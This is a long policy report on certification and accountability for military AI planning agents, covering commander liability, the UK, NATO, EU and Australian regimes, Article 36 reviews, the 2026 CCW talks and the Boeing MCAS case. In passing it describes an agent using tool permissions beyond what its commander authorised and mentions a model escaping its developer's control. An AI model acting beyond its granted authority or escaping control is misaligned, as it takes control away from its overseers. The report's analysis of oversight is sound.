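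Commanders also answer for their own orders. The bridge collapse isn't a war crime, since nobody attacked the farmer. But suppose the agent ranks targets and proposes striking a building that an old record lists as an ammunition store. Families now shelter there. A commander who knows about the families and orders the strike anyway can't blame the agent. If the commander believed the record, the strike would be much harder to prosecute as a war crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. American military law can also punish negligence, as dereliction of duty, and the law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to check what they are attacking.

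If one in 100 of an agent's proposals is seriously wrong, a commander who receives 300 can foresee a few serious mistakes, but not which proposals will contain them. Foreseeing this is usually not enough to show that the commander knew a particular strike would hit civilians. It is still a good reason to require checks, so a commander who ordered none would have a poor excuse.

New information changes what a commander can foresee. If staff find three outdated building records in a database on Monday, it is much harder to defend a strike on Wednesday that relies on the same database without a check. Test reports, warnings and incident logs therefore help establish what a commander should have known.

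Commanders also need to know what the agent is able to do. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent can use any authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander explicitly authorised that use. A commander may not have expected the agent to message a unit directly, but could easily have asked what permissions it had.

Holding a developer's staff criminally responsible is much harder. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) asks who is responsible under international criminal law when private companies' designs shape the use of force long before a battle. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and an engineer who trained a general-purpose model will rarely know about a particular unlawful attack.

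### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody whom we can fairly blame for what an autonomous weapon does. He thought that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considered three candidates:

- The programmers may have openly said that the machine could behave unpredictably. The more it learns and decides for itself, the less its choices are theirs.
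- The commander ordered its use, but the order didn't determine which target it chose.
- The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

The most common reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to use the machine. A driver who knows that the brakes are failing is to blame for the crash, even without knowing where it will happen. Sparrow anticipated this reply, but thought it unfair to blame the commander once the machine was autonomous enough. For a planning agent, the reply is convincing if the commander knew the error rate and had a real alternative, but much less convincing if the commander was told only that the agent had "been through testing".

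*Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, compares autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable rate of failure. If a product fails more often than that, its makers are to blame, and if the limit was too generous, the people who set it are to blame. If the product fails within a well-chosen limit, nobody is to blame, and Simpson and Müller don't think the lack of anyone to blame makes the product wrong to use. This approach makes good sense for bridges, but nobody has agreed on a tolerable rate for planning agents, and testers can only show that the real rate is below a fairly loose bound.

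Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that blame is only part of the problem, because people also expect someone to explain what happened. An inquiry into the bridge collapse could reasonably blame the officer who didn't check and still fail to explain why the agent relied on that note instead of a newer one.

Sparrow's argument applies less directly to an agent that only makes proposals, since a person approves each one. But the opposite danger is that the person nearest the machine is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". An officer who had to review 20 plans an hour could easily be blamed this way.

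### The state

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, a state at war is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations of the convention's rules. The state couldn't avoid this responsibility by blaming software that its forces chose to use. But compensation requires a violation, and an accident caused by a lawful convoy may not be one.

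The farmer's family would also struggle to win compensation in an American court. The law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. The military can make voluntary payments. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, but it did not admit legal liability, and the Navy did not prosecute anyone.

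### What does a signature change?

An official who signs a risk acceptance doesn't normally become personally liable for damage the agent causes, because federal employees are generally immune from negligence suits over their official work. The signature records that the official knew about a hazard, saw certain evidence and decided to go ahead. Investigators can ask whether that decision was reasonable, and superiors can discipline the official if it wasn't. The signature doesn't excuse a commander who later learns that the hazard is worse than the official believed.

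A signature can also help the contractor defend itself in court. If an official signed to accept the risk that bridge notes may be outdated, the contractor can show that the government knew about the danger. The government is usually immune from suits over policy choices like this one. The signature may therefore make the official more accountable within the department while making it harder for injured people and their families to win compensation. Congress would have to provide another way to pay them.

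In several situations nobody has clearly signed for the risk:

| Situation | Who has signed? |
|---|---|
| A listed hazard causes an accident | The official who accepted it |
| Nobody had identified the hazard | Nobody |
| A poor plan loses a battle without causing an accident | Probably nobody, because the safety standard doesn't cover it |
| The agent's memory has changed since the tests | An official, but for the agent as it was then |
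| A headquarters lets a drafting agent send orders | Nobody, unless the programme rates the agent again |
| Officers stop reading proposals before approving them | The officers, but only for each proposal |

Richard and colleagues suggest giving each remaining uncertainty an owner and an expiry date, which would close some of these gaps. If an official had approved the bridge notes for 30 days and the bridge collapsed on day 40, investigators would know whom to ask why the agent was still using the notes.

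## How do other countries and alliances certify military AI?

No government or alliance is publicly known to certify that an AI agent plans well over many steps. Britain and Australia come closest, because both hold officials accountable for the risks of planning tools as well as weapons. In the United States, by contrast, an agent that only drafts plans needs little more than a purchase decision and an authority to operate. NATO has agreed on principles but leaves most approvals to its members, and the European Union excludes military systems from its AI law.

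### The United Kingdom

The main British rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics, so it would apply to the force-allocation agent even if the agent only drafted proposals. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the risk from their output is low. Military staff could disagree about whether this exclusion applies to an assistant that drafts estimates for a campaign.

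A project team first assesses the ethical risk, which under JSP 936 includes unreliability and physical harm as well as bias. The team rates the risk by impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve the project. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee. The service or agency that owns the project can approve Moderate and Minor risks itself.

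A weakness of the rating is that the team rates the risk that would remain if every control worked as intended. Suppose the force-allocation agent would be a Major risk on its own, but only a Moderate one if a staff officer reviewed each proposal. The approval would then stay within the service, even if nobody had measured how many bad proposals that officer catches.

Each of the 17 defence organisations, which range from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When an AI system moves from development into operations, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

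The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) makes clear that these officers ensure their organisation has the right processes, but are not certifiers. The people who run each project manage most of its risks. An excellent statement from the Army would therefore show that the Army supervises its AI projects properly, but not that any one agent gives good advice about fuel.

### What evidence Britain asks for

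Under JSP 936, testers must show that the system works across its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant for, including realistic edge cases, and that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside those conditions. After an update, they must retest the old behaviour as well as test the new. The ministry accepts that individual AI decisions may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to show the overall level of risk. Relying on testing in this way is reasonable for software that recognises vehicles in photographs, but harder to defend for a planning agent, because tests reveal less about how it will behave in use.

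The directive sets no error rates and no interval between tests. Once a system is in service, its owners must monitor it "at an appropriate rate". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* objects that contracts do not yet spell out this requirement in concrete terms, and notes that Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI. It is also unclear whether an agent counts as updated after a month of collecting notes. If it does not, the duty to retest may never apply to those notes, though they are the most important change.

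JSP 936 is more helpful on what counts as good enough. When AI takes over a task from people, such as route planning, the directive says a team may argue that the risk is no greater than before. A team could therefore justify the force-allocation agent by showing that it makes no more bad proposals than experienced planners do.

The ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and a team that can't meet a requirement may assess the extra risk and manage it instead. A project under pressure could use this to avoid the harder tests. But the ministry must not adopt a system if the uncertainty about it is too great for the intended use. If a fielded system starts to behave outside its acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

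### Safety cases and military aviation

For systems that could injure people, JSP 936 also relies on the safety case, a long-established British practice of making an assurance case about safety. Where relevant, defence standard 00-056 applies to whole systems and 00-055 to software. The software standard covers machine learning but not other kinds of AI.

British experience also shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must already be safe. They treated the safety case as paperwork to finish. A headquarters could easily make the same mistake with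 an agent that has given good advice for a year, especially if each month's safety case is mostly copied from the last.

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 in response to the review. The authority regulates military flying independently of the commanders who need the aircraft, and certifies the design of new types. Senior officers called duty holders are personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate, and must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This system covers a drone's flight-control software, but normally not a theatre staff's planning software, because it isn't part of an aircraft.

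### New British guidance and tools

British guidance from 2026 deals more with producing evidence than with who signs for it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* (2026), updated in January, describes a changing approach to testing equipment in general. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's hub for AI, has also published a practitioner's handbook. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook has templates for "model cards", which describe a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which record the risks of the whole system. It also sets out when a team should refer a problem to more senior people. Its section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

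The centre's AI Model Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The ministry designed it to compare up to 100 models at once on measures such as reliability and robustness. It screens suppliers before fuller testing ahead of deployment.

Outsiders can't fully check how the British system works. Part 2 of JSP 936, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, isn't publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for AI project teams. *The UK's AI Principles* includes sample questions about how a system might fail, who would suffer, and what would happen if the armed forces didn't use it. The last question is useful because rejecting a good planner also has drawbacks.

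Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the UK defence directive JSP 936 in 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and how people work with AI. According to PulseAugur's AI-generated summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive provides a foundation but needs better methods and guidance.

### NATO's principles and its review board

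NATO members have committed to six principles for the AI they develop or consider deploying. The *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) lists lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to AI in general, so they cover planning tools as well as weapons.

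NATO's AI strategy provides for testing throughout a system's life, including through "NATO and/or national certification procedures", but it doesn't create a NATO certificate. A member can therefore approve its own agent under national rules, and another member may ask for different evidence.

The review board was meant to narrow those differences. Each member nominates one person to the board, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard, including quality controls, to turn the principles into checks for new projects. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the target. The board was still developing the standard in November 2024, according to JSP 936, and it is unclear whether it has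 finished since. The board serves as a forum and helps members apply the principles, but it isn't known to have any power to approve or block a system.

NATO also buys AI for its own headquarters. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's missions. The official who accepted the operational risk is not publicly known.

### National agents in one coalition network

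Suppose a British agent estimates how much fuel is available in a theatre and sends the figure to an agent at a NATO headquarters. That agent decides which brigade moves first, and a German agent books the trains. Officials in London, Brussels and Berlin may each have approved their own agent on good evidence, but none of them approved the three agents working together. If the British agent counts all the fuel physically present, and the NATO agent treats all of it as unreserved, the brigade could run out halfway.

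Under Britain's JSP 936, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that any foreign AI Britain uses meets British policy, and there must be a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI with a partner, the officer should be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The check on foreign AI is stricter, because "must" in JSP 936 marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation.

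Both checks depend on what the ally discloses. It may classify its test results or be unable to share a developer's commercial secrets. The British officer then has to rely largely on the ally's word. That might be acceptable for software that doesn't change, but the ally could replace its AI model a month later without telling the UK.

The number of connections adds to the problem. If each of NATO's 32 members brought one agent, there would be 496 pairs to check, and 31 of them would need rechecking whenever one country changed its agent. NATO already runs exercises in which members test whether their systems can exchange data. These would show whether the fuel figure arrived in the right format, but not necessarily whether both agents used the same definition of "available".

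### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for high-risk AI, but Article 2(3) excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private companies as well as ministries. Governments wanted to keep control of national security, and the Act's preamble also describes international law as a more suitable framework for military AI.

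The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a contractor sells the force-allocation agent only to armies, the Act doesn't apply. If it also sells the agent to a civil protection agency for moving fire engines, the contractor must meet any duties the Act sets for that civilian use, but the army's use stays exempt. If an army lends its agent to the agency during a flood, the preamble makes the agency responsible for compliance.

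The EU AI Act's military exclusion refers to AI systems, but the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can include the model inside a military agent. A frontier developer that sells a model commercially in Europe must document it and, if the model is among the most powerful, assess and reduce its wider risks. These duties still apply if an army also uses the model. A defence ministry could benefit indirectly, but the developer reports to the EU's AI Office, and the developer's evaluations are unlikely to cover military tasks such as moving a brigade under fire.

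No EU official certifies military planning agents, and each member state decides whether to approve them. The EU has some influence through funding. The European Defence Fund can't support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that would strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets. Its rules exempt early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The ban wouldn't cover a planning agent that only proposed troop movements.

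The European Defence Agency, which helps member states cooperate on equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025. Written by a working group of experts, it covers how to develop and assess such systems, including standards and human factors. The paper is advisory, and the agency has no power to approve a country's system. The agency has had some success with a similar approach in aviation, where a forum it hosts wrote common military airworthiness requirements that countries adopt in their own rules. Agreement was easier there because engineers already knew much about what makes an aircraft fail.

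### Australia and China

The Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. The policy covers all AI in the department and the armed forces, for both fighting and support work, and explicitly includes frontier models, so it clearly applies to planning agents.

At each stage of a system's life, one identifiable "Accountable Officer" is responsible for it. This officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next officer before handing over. The officer also chooses how people will control the system, for example by approving each action or by supervising the system while it acts. Officers remain accountable for work they delegate. If the force-allocation agent moved from a purchasing office to a headquarters, investigators could later find out who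 had accepted which risk, and when.

The policy is much less specific about evidence. It requires robust testing in proportion to the risk, but it sets no pass mark and doesn't require the tester to be independent of the project. An older method document from the Australian Department of Defence recommends that contractors with higher-risk AI supply a plan for legal and ethical assurance. This could give the officer better information, although the plan only describes how evidence will be produced.

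China's public documents set out diplomatic positions but don't describe a procedure for approving military AI or name the officials who would sign the approval. In a 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, China described unacceptable ones as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, very few would qualify, and a planning agent that a commander can switch off would not. The Chinese military may well have strict internal tests, but outsiders can't tell.

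### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, is the nearest thing to a common approval rule. It applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers generally ask:

- whether a treaty or customary rule already bans the weapon
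- whether it would cause unnecessary suffering
- whether forces can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects
- whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment
- whether forces can use it as intended while distinguishing civilians, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking precautions

They judge the weapon's normal or expected use, and don't have to foresee every possible misuse.

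The article lets each state decide who carries out the review and what tests they need, and doesn't require states to publish their reviews. The protocol binds 174 states, but only around 20 countries are publicly known to carry out reviews systematically. That estimate is several years old, and other states may review weapons in secret. Two NATO members, the United States and Turkey, haven't joined the protocol, though the United States conducts reviews under its own policy. Allies can therefore bring weapons to the same operation after different legal checks.

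The protocol doesn't define "means or method of warfare", so it is hard to say whether a planning agent needs a review. The case for one is fairly strong if the agent ranks buildings for attack, since its mistakes could lead directly to an unlawful strike, and much weaker if it moves supply trucks. Australia tells staff to ask lawyers at the earliest opportunity whether a review is necessary, and at which stages. This is better than leaving engineers to guess, but the instruction concerns AI in weapon systems, so lawyers might never be asked about a stand-alone planner.

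A legal review also assumes that the weapon will keep behaving roughly as it did when the lawyers examined it. Suppose they approve a target-ranking agent after tests in open country. Six weeks into a campaign, the agent stores a note that lorries parked near a certain school usually carry ammunition. It starts to rank every lorry there as a target, including those delivering food. Nobody has bought a new weapon or changed any software, so it is not at all clear that the duty to review applies again.

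Lawyers could reduce the problem by approving the system only within enforced limits, such as a ban on proposing targets near a school, or by requiring another review once the system has changed by an agreed amount. But nobody has validated how large that amount should be, or how long a certificate should last.

### The November 2026 review conference

Some states want new rules as well as better reviews. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether they should be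 legally binding.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on the 21st, after overnight talks. The parties gave the expert group two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

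Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, but that committee votes by majority and includes states outside the convention.

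The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so even a strict treaty would probably not cover an agent that proposes moves to a commander, though it could cover one that sends targets straight to launchers. Governments would most likely still test and approve systems themselves, as they do under the convention's existing protocols.

| Regime | Who signs | On what evidence | Are planning tools covered? |
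|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The owning organisation, a defence-wide committee, the second permanent secretary or ministers, depending on the risk | An ethical risk assessment, tests across the stated conditions of use, and a safety case where people could be hurt | Yes, explicitly |
| NATO | Mostly national officials | Six principles, applied through national or NATO procedures | Yes, in principle |
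| European Union | No EU official; each member state decides | None required by the AI Act for purely military systems | No |
| Australia | The Accountable Officer for each stage of the system's life | Documented risks, limitations and controls, with tests in proportion to the risk | Yes |
| China | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Article 36 | Whoever each state chooses | A legal analysis of the expected use, usually drawing on test data | Only if the tool counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare |
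| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Nobody yet | None yet; an instrument may follow by 2028 | Probably not |

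## Who should do the certifying?

A certifier of planning agents would need access to both the model and the classified missions it serves, and the skill to judge them. It would also need to be independent of anyone who gains from approval, able to stop an agent's use, and accountable for bad decisions. None of the five obvious candidates meets all these requirements. The ratings below are judgements, and a new law or a better contract could change several of them.

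| Candidate | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Power to stop use | Answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, but rarely the missions | Best on the model | None | Can refuse to sell, but may be unable to recall | To customers, and sometimes in court |
| Buying programme | The missions, and the model if the contract says so | Varies, and often depends on the contractor | Weak | Can refuse delivery | To its superiors |
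| Independent office in the ministry | The missions, and the model if the contract says so | Good on weapons, thinner on AI | Strong towards programmes, weaker towards the minister | Indirect at present | To the minister and legislators |
| Civilian AI institute | Models, mostly by agreement | Good on models, weak on campaigns | Strong towards the military | None | To its own department |
| Licensed private auditor | Whatever the client opens | Varies | Weak if the client chooses and pays | None, unless a law requires its approval | Loss of licence, or lawsuits |

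### The developer and the buying programme

A developer can't be neutral about its own model, but what it knows about the model would help someone else certify it. Vincent reports that the Banks–Gillibrand bill would make large suppliers disclose more of this information, including who has access to a model's weights and training.

The buying programme can get information by requiring it in the contract. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract language for language models, described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials can ask how a company trained and evaluated its model, and a company that receives written notice of an apparent violation has 15 business days to respond. The guidance carries out President Trump's order against "woke" AI, but one of its two principles is that a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge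 uncertainty. A programme could arguably send a notice if the force-allocation agent invents a fuel figure, although three weeks is a long time to wait during a campaign.

Even with that information, the programme would be certifying an agent that it had chosen itself.

### What happened when Boeing certified for the regulator

Civil aviation shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer does much of the certifying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner design, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate. Since 2009 a unit of employees paid by Boeing has checked designs on the FAA's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

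Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It could push the plane's nose down, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would rarely operate, so the FAA gave it little attention. Boeing later changed the software so that it could move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

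The House Transportation Committee, which finished its own investigation in September 2020, found that at least four of Boeing's delegates, employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, had known about a worrying simulator test and had not reported it to the agency. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond in about four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

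Unlike some other inquiries, a committee set up by the transportation secretary did not blame delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process and that the delegation system was effective, though it recommended improvements. Congress also kept the system, but a law it passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf at large manufacturers. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilot behavior before delegating reviews of critical design features.

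### Does the comparison hold for military AI?

Much of this could easily happen with a planning agent. Boeing described MCAS as a small modification, which reduced scrutiny, and calling an agent "advisory" can have the same effect. MCAS changed after engineers first assessed it, and an agent's behaviour can also change after assessment as its memory fills with notes. Boeing relied on pilots to catch a failure but had no good evidence that they could do so in time, and a headquarters may be relying on its staff officers in the same way.

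The military case is harder in other respects. The FAA is separate from Boeing and the airlines, and it can ground an aircraft. Even so, China and several European countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. If the Pentagon certified its own planning agent, it would be the customer, the user and the regulator at once, and no foreign authority could take the agent out of service if the Pentagon was slow to act.

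The FAA's delegates also had detailed written standards, and MCAS was ordinary software that an engineer could analyse line by line. Nobody has comparable standards for campaign planning, so even an honest delegate would not know exactly what to check. Mistakes would also be harder to find afterwards. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from both crashes and published their findings, but the records of a failed military plan would be classified, and the enemy's actions might explain the failure just as well as the agent's.

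The comparison with airliners is weakest on the effects of delay. If a new airliner arrives a year late, passengers fly in an older one, but an army that waits a year for a good planning tool may lose soldiers in the meantime.

### A joint board inside the Pentagon

The most detailed proposal for certifying military AI comes from Courtney, the Navy engineering officer, in his paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's 2026 symposium. He points out that if the Air Force certifies an AI tool that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers have no obligation even to read the Air Force's assurance case. He proposes a joint certification board, with members from every service, that would use three tiers:

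| Tier | Examples | Process | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries | Automated security scans and benchmarks | 72 hours |
| 2 | Logistics optimisation, intelligence analysis aids | A service reviews how a model that another service has certified would fit its own systems | 15 days |
| 3 | Targeting, autonomous weapons | A full assurance case, with joint approval | No limit given |

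Matching the effort to the risk is sensible, but the force-allocation agent shows how much depends on the choice of tier. It moves supplies and engineers, so it looks like logistics optimisation and would probably go into Tier 2, yet a bad plan could leave a brigade without ammunition. The 15 days also cover only a second service's review, and Courtney doesn't explain how the first service should certify a Tier 2 model.

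He also proposes an "AI bill of materials", a package of documents that would accompany each model from one service to another. It would contain:

- a description of the model, its performance and its known biases
- a description of the training and test data
- a record of how the developer trained the model
- a list of any models or weights taken from elsewhere, with their licences
- a list of the software it depends on
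- the results of tests in which people attacked it
- the government's rights to use each part

This would save a certifier a lot of time. But a commercial developer may refuse to hand over the training record, because Courtney wants it to include settings and intermediate versions of the model that would be valuable to a rival. The list also describes a model better than it describes an agent. For a planning agent, it should add the tools the agent may use, its permissions, its standing instructions and the state of its memory.

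The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose office leads Agent Network, would chair the board. Courtney also wants technical standards from the department's seven priority AI projects, including Agent Network, to apply department-wide unless a service objects within 30 days with a technically sound alternative. The same official could therefore run a project, write the standard for it and chair the board that certifies it. A chair with no stake in the projects would be better.

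Courtney also acknowledges that the board could become a bottleneck, and he doubts that Navy testers would willingly accept a ruling that an Army-certified model is fit for use at sea. He suggests rotating vice-chairs and a clause that would return certification to the services if the board missed its own deadlines in its first 18 months. He does not estimate the cost.

### An independent office or a civilian institute

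The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation already has access to military missions and doesn't run the programmes. Schmidt and Guertin want the office to stay free to give blunt assessments. They also want Congress to make programmes set aside enough time for operational tests, even if that delays fielding, but they don't ask for the office to have a veto.

An independent office with a veto looks like the best of the five choices, mainly because Congress could fix its weaknesses, whereas no law could make a developer indifferent to its own sales. Congress could pay for AI specialists, require contracts to give them access to the model, and forbid a headquarters from using certain agents without the office's approval. But the 2025 cut showed that a defense secretary can shrink such an office quickly, so Congress would have to protect its staff as well as its powers.

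A civilian institute would be safer from that kind of pressure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is building up its ability to test models, and in July 2026 it announced a platform that grades them in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Data that developers have never seen makes a test harder to game. But the institute would struggle to judge whether a model's plan for moving a brigade was good, and it can't stop a headquarters from using one.

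Current policy also gives the government no general power to block a model's release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine certain models before release. The agency has the security clearances that civilian testers often lack. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so a model that plans poorly could still pass.

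### Private auditors

Some companies that sell AI to the military also want more outside testing. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls for a "robust third-party testing and evaluation capacity" and says that the Pentagon's test organisation, which developed around hardware, needs time to adapt. The point is reasonable, but Scale AI could earn money from both agents and tests if outside testing grows. It builds the agents for Thunderforge and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, has worked with the Pentagon on tests for military AI models since February 2024. A buyer should at least forbid the company to test its own products or those of its competitors.

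The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends that the Pentagon lead the testing instead of its vendors, and that it require companies to take part in benchmark tests before they can win a contract. The memo suggests adding $10 million to a $10 million budget for testing and research. Even the combined $20 million would be very little compared with the $500 million contract that the Pentagon awarded Scale AI in May.

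The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for outside auditors. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It does not name a common auditor or set a common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

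The accord could affect military AI indirectly, since some of the companies that signed it supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. An auditor might examine how a company controls the model inside a military agent. But the auditor's job is to check the company's safeguards, and none of the four layers provides for an audit of a headquarters. Gary Barlet of the cybersecurity company Illumio told MeriTalk that the accord needs more focus on what happens once a system is running inside an agency (*Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*). In the same article, Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure said auditors need records of what a model did after deployment. Many of those records would be secret for a planning agent.

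State laws go further than the accord in some ways. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of such models, and checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company must publish a redacted report. Skipping the audit carries a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which a company of this size could easily afford.

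A commander would learn little about a planning agent from the Illinois audit. The law covers catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. It also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A military certifier could still read the published report to learn whether the developer follows its own safety rules.

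California has come closer to licensing auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The first law's framework is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A state also can't give its auditors access to classified missions. The Pentagon could choose and pay some of the registered auditors and grant them security clearances itself. They would then depend less on the developer but more on the Pentagon.

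All of these schemes assume that auditors have something definite to check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes a proposed federal framework, saying that its third-party audits and procurement gate depend on unstated earlier steps. For planning agents, one missing step is an agreed way to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### The case for speed

Certification takes time, whoever does it, and a headquarters that plans more slowly than its enemy may send reinforcements to a place the fighting has already left. In 2024 the Navy updated the software of its Aegis combat system at sea as it adapted to Houthi attacks, and a two-year approval would have made those updates too late to help. Scale AI argues that China is as determined as the United States to adopt military AI, and estimates that only about 100 of the department's thousands of AI and software programmes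 are moving as fast as the new buying rules allow. The company profits from faster buying, but Pentagon officials have also complained about delays.

Slow certification can also defeat its own purpose. If a department adopts a new model every three months and certification takes two years, each certificate will arrive eight models late. Commanders would then have to choose between an obsolete certified agent and a better uncertified one.

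Schmidt and Guertin agree that forces must adapt quickly, but argue that skipping tests often just postpones the delay. Troops who don't trust a new system may use it cautiously or leave it switched off. Schmidt and Guertin also cite cases in which forces discovered only after receiving new equipment that a drone couldn't link with a Navy ship, or that an AI guidance system failed under jamming. A rival's haste is a weak reason to skip testing, because the rival's agent may also be bad.

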